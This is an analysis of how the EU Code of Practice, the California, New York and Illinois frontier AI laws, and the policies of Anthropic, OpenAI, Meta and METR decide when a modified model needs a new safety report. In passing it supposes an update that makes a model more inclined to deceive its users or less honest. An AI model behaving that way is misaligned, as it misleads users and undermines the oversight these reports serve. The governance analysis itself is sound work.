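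### When a signatory must update its Model Report

Models with systemic risk also need a Model Report. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, centers this report on the provider's detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The provider must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and must update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification has been materially undermined.

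The chapter gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so. Further post-training, new tools and more computation at answer time are the chapter's own examples. (Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for instance through access to the internet.)
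- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different kinds of system.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Something else suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate, such as a much better way of testing models.

This list covers much more than the one-third test. It includes propensities, which the Commission left out of its test for outside modifiers, and changes that add no training compute. The last two grounds can apply even if the provider has not changed the model.

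The list leaves unclear whether a material change in capability is always a ground for updating the safety documentation, or only when the change weakens the original justification. A provider might accept that its model has become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, but argue that its safeguards are strong enough for the original justification to stand. That argument fails on the first reading but may succeed on the second. The list's wording favours the first, stricter reading, since it presents such a change as an example of sufficient grounds. The chapter's instruction to interpret its terms in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating risk also supports that reading.

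A provider can also use the original report to prepare for later model updates. The justification must include a safety margin for possible improvements in capability after the assessment, and the report must describe how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months. If a provider predicts moderate gains in programming and sets a margin that covers them, the justification may still hold after an update that produces those gains. This is reasonable if the forecast is good, but the provider proposes the margin, and its size partly determines how much the model can change before a new report is due.

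Between full assessments, signatories run what the chapter calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests. The provider chooses when to run them and justifies the timing in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. It might test after a certain amount of additional compute or before it gives the model a new tool. These tests address the objection that a provider cannot know whether a change is material until it has tested for it.

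### Deadlines and the six-month update

| Situation | What the signatory must do, and when |
|---|---|
| A deliberate change to the model undermines the justification | Complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market |
| Other grounds arise, such as an incident | Complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of them |
| The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | Give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, subject to exceptions |
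| The provider has approved an update internally | Give the AI Office access within five business days |
| The provider needs longer and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith | Send an interim report without delay, and the full one up to 15 business days late |

The rule in the first row matters most for safety, because it requires the provider to finish its assessment before users receive the change. However, the AI Office may not have the result by then. A provider could approve its updated report on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and send the report the following Monday. If the provider used the longer delay, the AI Office would at first have only an interim report, which would include the provider's reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in the risk landscape but might not include the test results.

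A full assessment takes time because the provider has to identify and analyse the risks again, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and repeat the process. It may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. According to Samwald and colleagues, testing teams should have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That is about the whole interval between releases for a company that updates its model every month, so the company has a strong incentive to conclude that an update is immaterial.

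The six-month update limits how long a series of small changes can go unreported. A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified. The six-month duty applies only to a signatory's most capable models. It can stop applying to an older model once the signatory has a more capable one, even if far more people use the older model, but the other grounds for an update still apply.

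### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Under this category, providers don't have to repeat the most expensive work on a model that is no more dangerous than one they have already examined. For each risk, the provider compares the model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment that was reported to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The provider must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

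The newer model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference, for instance in tools, tendencies or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

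For these comparisons, a "model" is a single version, so a provider can compare an update with the version it replaces. If the update qualifies, the provider does not need outside evaluators for that risk, and it does not have to give independent researchers free access to study the model or publish a summary of its Model Report. It may also be able to skip the six-month report. The provider must still update the Model Report if the justification fails, and carry out the internal assessment that goes with that update.

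These rules have two weak points. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. A provider may also be able to compare each update only with the one before it. Ten updates that each raise a benchmark score by one point could then all pass as minor, although the last version scores ten points above the original. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty and forbids reliance on the category if there are other grounds to believe that risk has risen, but it does not require the provider to return to the first fully tested version. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

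### One update, followed through each duty

Suppose that in March a signatory released a model with systemic risk, trained with a total of 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In August it uses another 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, and it wants to replace the deployed version with the updated model under the same name.

Under the lifecycle rule, the updated model counts as the same model. The provider has already notified the Commission of it, and the extra 2% of compute does not require another notification. The April draft would have treated the updated model as a distinct model for the ordinary duties and as a version of the old one for systemic risk.

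In the Model Documentation Form, the provider updates the description of the training process, the data and energy figures, and the total compute, which becomes 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It keeps the March edition on file for the rest of the ten years. The part of the form meant for customers may contain almost nothing new.

When the provider must update its public training summary depends on where the programming tasks came from. If the provider's staff and its other models wrote them, and the March summary already disclosed such data, the change is probably not materially significant. The provider can then wait until the six-month date in September. If it took the tasks from a large new set of websites, it would probably have to publish a revised summary with the August version.

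Suppose the justification in a provider's March Model Report relied on tests in which the model broke into a simulated company network in only 8% of attempts, and the provider said the justification would fail at 20%. In August, after the provider deliberately changes the model, its automated tests show a success rate of 26%. Because the change pushed the rate past 20%, the provider must carry out a full assessment before release, normally with outside evaluators. It then adds a changelog to the report and gives the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it.

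If the tests had shown 9%, the provider could probably have released the new version as soon as it had done similar checks for the other risks that the Code always covers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation). The AI Office would learn about the change from the six-month report in September, several weeks after the public began using the new version. If that version counted as similarly safe for every risk, there might be no September report. Whether the provider spent a month testing or released the new version immediately would depend on its own automated tests and on a 20% limit that it had set itself.

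### Who can check the provider's judgement

The provider decides whether its justification still holds, but the AI Office can apply the "reasonable grounds" standard for itself and compare the conditions in the original report with the facts. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to keep a record of key decisions about systemic risk, show it to the AI Office on request, and review at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework. But a decision not to update produces no new report, so nothing may prompt the AI Office to ask for the record.

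Outside researchers can give a provider grounds to update its Model Report. Unless a model is similarly safe or safer, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A provider normally cannot hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. If the evaluators discover a dangerous ability that the Model Report does not mention, the provider will find it hard to claim it had no grounds for an update.

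The public sees much less, since the limits on publishing Model Reports also apply to updates. A signatory may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, even from a published summary. This confidentiality lets a provider describe a weakness to the AI Office that it could not safely publish. But a hospital or a software company that relies on the model cannot tell from the public record whether anyone reassessed it after the latest update.

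The detailed rules also apply to few companies. Clifford Chance reports that the safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would provide models with systemic risk. For all other models, the Code's update rules concern the technical documentation, and the training summary is the only document about an update that the provider must publish.

A provider that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act's general duties, but not by the Code's specific deadlines. The European Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and to report its measures to the AI Office, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The provider may also receive more requests for information, including about changes throughout a model's lifecycle. Orrick observes that the Commission identifies no legal basis for expecting non-signatories to report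 without being asked. A non-signatory could therefore release an update without a finished report and argue that its continuous assessment was adequate, and the Commission would have to show that it was not.

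## The phrase "substantially modified" in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. None of them defines the phrase. California's law defines twelve other terms (reproduced by Counsel Stack, an online legal library), New York's defines sixteen and Illinois's fifteen, but none of these terms concerns modification. The state laws also contain nothing like the Code of Practice's list of grounds for updating a Model Report.

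The three laws share their wording because the later legislatures borrowed from the earlier ones. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. A March 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the original text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists changes including a cut in maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois then modelled its act on both laws. A court ruling on the phrase in one state would not bind the others, but lawyers there would cite it.

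### What the report on a modified model contains

The laws require the same content for a modified model as for a new one. Every frontier developer must provide basic facts, and large ones must also provide summaries of risk assessments. The laws don't require the developer to describe what it changed or compare the two versions.

If a developer retrains a model and it becomes much better at finding software flaws, its languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions may all stay the same. A smaller developer could then reissue its old report with a new date. A large developer's summaries would be more informative, but they cover assessments made under its own framework, the standing document on managing catastrophic risk. The framework therefore influences how much new testing an update receives.

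Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare reports across versions. In all three states, a developer may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. It must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

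### The clause that leaves the criterion to developers

California's law requires a large developer's framework to cover ten matters. One is how the developer revisits and updates the framework, including "how the large frontier developer determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a transparency report. The full provision is in Counsel Stack's copy of section 22757.12.

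New York and Illinois copy this clause word for word, apart from the cross-reference at the end. But New York introduces the list of matters with different words, and the start dates and penalties also differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each matter | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each matter | How the developer "approaches" each matter |
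| When the clause starts to apply | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's phrase "in detail" could matter if a developer writes only that its safety team reviews each update and decides whether the change is substantial. That arguably describes an approach, so it may be enough in California, but it hardly explains in detail how the developer decides. A company that wants one framework for all three states has a reason to meet New York's standard.

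The clause can be read as letting developers define the phrase or as only requiring them to explain how they apply it. If the legislature delegated the test, a change is substantial when it meets the developer's own criterion. If the standard is objective, a developer could follow its criterion and still break the law because the criterion was too lax.

The wording mostly favours an objective standard. The duty to publish a report does not mention the framework, and it also applies to smaller developers, who have no framework. California's act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The word "enough" is evidence against that reading, since it implies that some substantial modifications need no report and that someone has to decide which ones do.

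The developer's own criterion will probably matter more. All three laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If the framework contains a clear criterion, the state's attorney general can compare it with what the developer released. Otherwise, the attorney general has to prove that a change was substantial, using technical evidence, most of which the developer holds.

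A developer that honestly but wrongly treats a change as minor has no express defence. The laws excuse false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception does not cover missing reports. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

Developers can also change their criterion. When a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could relax its criterion on 1 March, release an update under the relaxed version on 5 March, and publish the change and its reasons on 31 March. The attorney general could object that the published criterion was still in force on 5 March, and none of the laws settles whether it was.

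### Smaller frontier developers

A frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less does not have to publish a framework, so it need not state any criterion for substantial modification. This could be a start-up that has paid for an enormous training run but has few customers so far. It must still publish a transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified model, and it must decide for itself what "substantially modified" means.

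None of the three laws sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. California's and New York's penalties for missing documents apply only to large frontier developers, as do Illinois's in the version of the bill that one chamber sent to the other.

The remaining protections are fairly weak. California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers of any size from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation. The laws also leave other legal remedies in place, so an attorney general could try to use general consumer protection law over a missing transparency report, although it is uncertain whether that would work. California's legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

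A company's status can change each year because it depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a start-up's revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027. If it releases an update in December 2027, it only has to publish the basic facts. If it releases the same update in January 2028, it also has to summarize its risk assessments, and it faces a penalty if it publishes nothing.

### What the 10²⁶ threshold decides

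The definition of a frontier model determines only which models the laws cover. Although it mentions later training, it doesn't specify which updates need a report.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it. The developer doesn't have to publish a report, because the model is below the threshold of 10²⁶. A year later, the developer adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. Both amounts count under the laws, so the total is now 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the updated version is a frontier model. The developer has to publish a report when it deploys this version, presumably as a "new" frontier model, since the earlier version was not one.

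If the developer then adds another 10²⁴ operations, the total rises by about 1%. The threshold is no help in deciding whether this update, or even one a hundred times larger, is substantial, because a model already above the threshold stays above it after any further training.

The definition counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that fine-tuning of any size is a material modification. If "substantially modified" meant "materially modified", a developer would need a new report for every fine-tuned model it deployed. But courts usually presume that a legislature means different things by different words, so a developer can argue that a substantial modification must be more than a material one.

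It is less clear whether a change that leaves the weights untouched can count as a substantial modification. California and New York define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", and they define model weights separately. A regulator could argue that the system includes its filters and standing instructions, so removing a filter can substantially modify the model. A developer could reply that the laws distinguish a model from the software around it, because they refer to combining a model "with other software". On that view, adding a search tool changes the product but not the model. The regulator's argument is weaker in Illinois, where the act does not define an AI model.

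A developer must publish a report on a substantially modified model only if it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and Illinois extends this exception to research. A developer can therefore use a heavily modified model internally without publishing a report, but a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

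### When an outside company changes the model

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A software company downloads them, fine-tunes the model with 10²⁰ operations to help chemists plan experiments, and sells access to the result. The fine-tuning uses one three-millionth of the original training compute.

The company's version is probably still a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. The company also deploys the model by selling access to it. But the company is almost certainly not a frontier developer, which California and New York define as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. The company has used a millionth of that amount, so it owes no report.

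The original developer doesn't have to produce a report either. It deployed its own version when it published the weights, and its report describes that version. The legislatures evidently expected other people to modify these models, since their definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification. But the original developer hasn't made the chemistry version available, so nobody has to document it, even if the fine-tuning has made it much more useful to someone designing a chemical weapon.

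The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text is a little more open to interpretation. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, and it omits the words about what the person has used. A regulator could argue that the software company has trained a frontier model, and that the computing power behind that model, including the original run, meets the specifications. The more natural reading is that the company's own training has to use that much computing power. Otherwise, a hobbyist who fine-tuned an open frontier model at home would have to publish a transparency report before sharing it.

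Davis Wright Tremaine's list of activities outside New York's law does not include fine-tuning, so only the compute requirement excludes a company that fine-tunes.

The result is different if the software company fine-tunes the model through the original developer's API. The original developer then trains the modified version on its own servers and makes it available to the company, a third party, which looks like deployment by a frontier developer. If the modification is substantial, the original developer has to publish a report, and a popular fine-tuning service could produce thousands of such versions. Fine-tuning with the same data and amount of training can therefore require a report when the weights are secret but not when they are open.

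Whether a company must report a modification can depend on its earlier work as well as on the change itself. Suppose a company that has already trained its own frontier model downloads a competitor's open model, fine-tunes it lightly and releases it. The company is a frontier developer because of its earlier work, and the duty covers a modified version of "an existing frontier model", whoever trained the original. It would owe a report if the change was substantial, but a start-up without that earlier work would not owe one for the same change.

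An outsider that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to modify a model becomes a frontier developer itself. This threshold is fixed, while the EU's is one-third of the compute used to train the original model, so the state threshold is stricter for the largest models. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, an outsider that adds 1.2 × 10²⁶ passes the state threshold but not the EU one, which is about 1.7 × 10²⁶. If the original took 1.2 × 10²⁶, the EU threshold is 4 × 10²⁵, less than half the state one. New York and Illinois, unlike California, also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so companies there could not easily avoid the threshold by dividing the training among themselves.

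Incident reports may fill part of this gap, but only after something has gone wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a statement that accompanied Hochul's signature in December 2025. The statement describes an agreement under which a frontier developer may explain the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party. The amended act has no such provision in its section on incident reports. It requires a developer to report critical safety incidents that involve "its frontier models", and a developer could argue that a version modified by someone else is no longer its model.

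### Who could define the phrase

New York has the simplest way to settle what "substantially modified" means. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, implements the act. The text on the New York State Senate's website authorises DIGIT to adopt rules as needed and to consider additional publication requirements. DIGIT could therefore define a substantial modification, or require large developers to disclose which updates they judged too minor to report. From 2028 it must also produce an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

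DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026. Infobae's news report on the launch, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), repeats the duty to document a substantially modified model but does not define the term. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre's reviewers will be able to compare developers' criteria for substantial modification, which would be useful preparation for a rule. DIGIT has already issued guidance on another detail, the quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal-use risk, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

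New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a new AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit's first cases could show which changes she considers substantial.

California's Department of Technology has a much narrower role. It must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the act does not require it to consider "substantially modified". Its recommendations go to the legislature, so it cannot change a definition itself. The department sought public input on the three definitions until June 2026.

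The department could still help indirectly by recommending that "frontier developer" include companies that modify other developers' models, which would address the gap for those companies. In making its recommendations, it must consider how simple a definition is to apply, how early a company can tell whether it is covered, and whether outside parties can verify the answer. Outside parties would have difficulty verifying the answer if each developer set its own criterion.

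Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The annual audits cover the part of the act that sets the rules for both frameworks and transparency reports, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer released a substantially modified model without a report. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation and recommend improvements.

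The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor's reading of "substantially modified" is not binding, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment must not depend on the findings. Even so, published audits could gradually establish what auditors regard as substantial.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits and the framework duty do not start until January 2028. If the duty to publish transparency reports starts a year earlier, developers in 2027 will have to report on substantially modified models without having to state their criterion for substantial modification.

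Courts may have few opportunities to interpret the phrase. Only a state attorney general can seek the penalties, and only from large developers. In California, an employee could sue over retaliation after complaining that a transparency report was missing, but the employee would need only reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken the law, so the court might never have to decide whether the change to the model was substantial. If it did, it could look to AB 2013, a California law on training data that does define a substantial modification.

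### Whether developers should set the test

The best reason to leave the criterion to developers is that they can base it on how a change affects a particular model. The EU's one-third test has to work for every modifier, and it uses compute because a company can measure that before testing. A frontier developer already tests its own models and can use the results. It can also revise its criterion as new training methods appear, whereas a number in a statute stays the same until the legislature changes it.

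The criterion is also a public commitment that the state can enforce. Suppose a framework requires a new report whenever an update raises a model's success rate in simulated cyberattacks by at least ten percentage points. If the developer's own tests show a fifteen-point rise and the developer publishes no new report, the attorney general has a straightforward case.

But the same rule gives developers a reason not to write such a specific criterion. A developer whose criterion is precise and strict exposes itself to penalties that a competitor with a vague one can avoid. Two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only the more careful company would have to document it. Readers comparing their reports might then conclude that the careful company's models changed more often.

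Missing reports are also hard to detect, because none of the three laws requires a developer to announce a model update or to record why it considered the update insubstantial. The EU's Code of Practice does require signatories to keep records of key decisions about systemic risk. The penalties are modest. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, while fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of turnover.

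Flexibility is a good reason to let developers choose their tests and thresholds, but it does not explain why the laws lack a minimum standard, which a legislature could set without using compute. SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill, contains an exemption for a developer that does not "reasonably foresee any material difference" between a frontier model's capabilities and risks of critical harm and those of a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. This test still starts from the developer's judgement, but it specifies what the developer must compare, and a court could decide whether the judgement was reasonable.

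## How developers decide which of their updates to document

California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) leaves it to large frontier developers to state how they decide that a modified model needs a new transparency report. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, counts twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. Such policies can differ widely on updates. Anthropic compares a model's capabilities with those of earlier models, OpenAI checks whether its reasons for accepting the risk still hold, and Meta lists kinds of change, including a large increase in compute.

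Some of these policies have no legal force. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. California can penalise Anthropic for departing from the compliance framework, but not simply for departing from the voluntary policy. The voluntary policy is still useful evidence, because its published history shows Anthropic replacing a numerical trigger with a judgement. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but its summary of the proposal does not define that phrase either.

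### Anthropic's former compute trigger

From October 2024, Anthropic planned a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods. If new methods let a developer reach the same result with half the computation, each FLOP counts double:

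rise in effective compute = rise in training compute × rise in efficiency

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, gives the example of tripling both compute and efficiency, for a combined ninefold increase. Under the old rule, a fourfold increase, such as from doubling both, was enough to require an assessment. Without any gain in efficiency, Anthropic would have had to add three times the original compute to reach that threshold. Under the EU's test, an outside modifier becomes a provider after adding one-third of the original compute, a ninth as much.

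The fourfold trigger would therefore have caught few updates to a released model, and the time limit mattered more. Suppose Anthropic had assessed a model in January and then improved it with monthly rounds of reinforcement learning that together added 2% to its training compute. The increase would have been far less than fourfold, but by July six months of improvements would have accumulated and a new assessment would have been due.

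Anthropic doubled the original three-month interval because it found that teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This supports the argument that a low threshold can take time away from useful safety work, although the evidence is one company's account of its own workload.

The old rule was limited as a public standard. It required an assessment but not a published document, although Anthropic introduced reports on capabilities and safeguards in the same revision and planned to post overviews of them. Outsiders also could not apply the rule themselves, because they would have needed Anthropic's compute and efficiency figures, and developers usually keep such figures secret.

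### What replaced the trigger

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped both figures. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing all its publicly deployed models together and explaining why it considers their risks justified. New models still get separate system cards, but the policy does not specify which updates should get one.

If Anthropic deploys a model between Risk Reports that it considers "significantly more capable" than earlier models, it commits to publish an analysis of that model. In February, it compared the new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. By July, it was comparing the new model with every model for which it had published an analysis of the risks of chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research, whether in a system card or another document.

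Suppose a Risk Report in March covers model A. In May, Anthropic releases model B, which is much more capable, and analyses its risks in a system card. In June it releases model C, which is slightly more capable than B. Model C needs an analysis under the February wording because it is much more capable than A, but not under the July wording, because the comparison now includes B.

The new wording avoids repetition. It also limits how far small updates can add up to a large undocumented change, since Anthropic compares a new model only with models whose risks it has already published something about. But the published analysis could be brief, because Anthropic prescribes detailed contents only for its Risk Reports, not for the other documents that can serve this purpose.

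For public models, Anthropic's rule requires an analysis between Risk Reports only when capability increases. If an update made a model more inclined to deceive its users but no more capable, Anthropic could wait to analyse the change until the next Risk Report, which might be almost six months away. The rule for models it uses only internally is broader because it depends on risk. Anthropic commits to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Anthropic either keeps the safeguards described in a Risk Report or reports noteworthy changes to them, generally in a later Risk Report.

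Anthropic decides all of this itself. Its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, approves each Risk Report. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether its substantive judgements were right. It is harder for outsiders to check whether a model was "significantly" more capable than whether a Risk Report appeared on time. Without a numerical threshold, two careful readers of the same published test scores could disagree about whether a ten-point gain is enough.

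### OpenAI's test for models sold in the EU

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, on 28 May 2026. The framework treats the Model Report required by the Code and California's transparency report as the same document, but its rule for updating that document applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

The rule follows the Code's "reasonable grounds" standard. OpenAI's examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

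OpenAI gives no criterion for when a model is "substantially modified" under California's law. This omission may matter little if OpenAI sells the same model in the EU and California and updates one report for both. But the EU rule concerns whether a justification still holds, while the California phrase concerns how much the model has changed. If OpenAI relied on strong safeguards to conclude that the EU rule required no update, California's attorney general could still argue that the company had substantially modified the model.

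The attorney general could also argue that the framework omits something the statute requires. OpenAI might reply that the law requires only a description of how it "approaches" each matter, and that its section on model reports provides one. That reply is weak for this clause, because a rule that OpenAI expressly confines to the EU gives little information about how it decides in California.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exception is narrower, because the model's propensities and affordances must also have stayed the same. If OpenAI connected a model to users' email accounts without changing its capabilities, OpenAI's exception, as worded, could apply, but the Code's could not. This wording comes from what OpenAI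 describes as a public summary of its framework for the Code, so the full version may be closer to the Code's wording.

OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests to find out whether a report needs updating when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. This wording commits it to very little. OpenAI acknowledges that a single round of capability tests gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. A report can therefore become inaccurate even if OpenAI never changes the model's weights.

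The framework assigns responsibility for legal compliance to OpenAI's operating company in the United States and to its Irish subsidiary in the EU. It does not name the person or team that decides whether an update needs a new report.

### Meta's list of changes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the term "preparedness report" for the public document on a model's risks, test results and safeguards. Meta publishes one when it releases a model that it has pre-trained from scratch. For an existing model, it lists several kinds of change that call for a new report:

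- a significant update that involves a substantial increase in compute
- an update that takes the model past one of Meta's risk thresholds
- other significant changes that materially increase its capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity or biology, for example through new tools, surrounding software, or the ability to process images or sound

This list covers changes that a compute test would miss. If Meta gave a model a code interpreter that made it much better at attacking computer systems, the model would need a new report even though its training compute had not changed.

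The compute criterion also prevents Meta from avoiding a report by dividing a large update into small ones, a problem that the European Commission's guidelines leave open. Meta compares each update with the total compute of the last version that had a published report. If Meta releases five updates that each add 10% of that version's compute, the fifth has 50% more compute than the documented version, and Meta has to judge whether that 50% is substantial. But Meta gives no figure for a "substantial" increase, so it could still decide that 50% was not enough.

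Meta also promises to update an existing report when a change in circumstances, such as a major incident or a move from a closed release to an open one, materially alters its earlier risk assessment. An open release leaves the weights the same but lets anyone download and modify them. The rule could also cover a change in a model's propensities if Meta considered it important enough. Meta publishes a separate description of how it wants its models to behave, tests them against it, and includes the results in its preparedness reports. The results could show that an update had made a model less honest, but only if Meta repeated the tests on the updated version.

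Meta's timing for publishing reports is looser than the state laws require. Meta says it will publish "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so the report could come after the release. Meta may also try a new version on a limited percentage of its users before releasing it more widely. If it expects that version to be more capable in a dangerous area, it makes a preliminary assessment before the trial but publishes the report with the wider release. Under the state laws, such a trial may count as deployment unless its main purpose is to evaluate the model.

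Meta is the most specific of the three about who decides. Its Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for risk assessments and preparedness reports, and its Chief AI Officer must approve deployment. Outsiders can see some of the relevant changes, such as a new tool or an open release, and can test a model whose weights Meta has published. But they depend on Meta for its compute totals and for any tests of a closed model without its safeguards.

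### The three criteria compared

| | Anthropic: voluntary policy, July 2026 | OpenAI: legal framework, May 2026 | Meta: second version of its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Capability for public models, risk for internal ones | Whether the reasons for accepting the risk still hold | Compute, risk thresholds, capabilities, tools and types of input or output |
| Time limits | A Risk Report every three to six months | A decision on updates every six months | No fixed interval for public reports |
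| New tools | No separate rule | Counts if an integration materially increases risk | Counts if it materially increases relevant capabilities |
| Changed safeguards | Reports noteworthy changes, usually in a later Risk Report | No separate rule | Counts if it materially alters the risk assessment |
| Who decides | The company, with an officer who interprets the policy | Names no one for this decision | A named director, under the Chief AI Officer |
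| What an outsider can check | Publication dates, published scores and an annual review of procedure | Published system cards | Visible new features, published test results and open weights |
| Left undefined | "Significantly more capable" | California's "substantially modified" | A "substantial" increase in compute |

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version improves on the last one but still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The same criticism applies to much of the table. Developers that promise to report "material" or "significant" changes are addressing the right subject, but they don't explain how an outsider could tell whether they had broken that promise.

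### METR's example framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for an imaginary developer. It is a useful comparison because METR has no models to sell. The draft originally illustrated the EU Code of Practice, and METR added California's requirements in November 2025. METR does not recommend the text as an ideal policy, and it warns that a developer that copied it might not fully comply with either set of rules.

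METR separates the decision to test a model from the decision to assess it fully. The imaginary developer runs light, possibly automated tests at fixed points:

- each time effective compute doubles
- after each phase of post-training
- before it gives the model new tools or gives new teams access to it
- before it uses the model for significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

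The developer carries out a full assessment before release, and again whenever the model's capabilities, propensities, configuration or affordances change materially, or when the assumptions behind the developer's decision to accept the risk do. It also repeats the full assessment every six months for its most capable models, with the exceptions the Code allows.

Anthropic's former rule used effective compute to schedule a comprehensive assessment, so a low threshold would have meant a lot of work. METR uses it to schedule a light test, so it can set the threshold at a doubling. A model whose effective compute rose fourfold would be tested at twice and at four times the starting level. If the developer then updated the model every month with a little reinforcement learning, it would test the model every month, even if compute rose by less than 1% each time.

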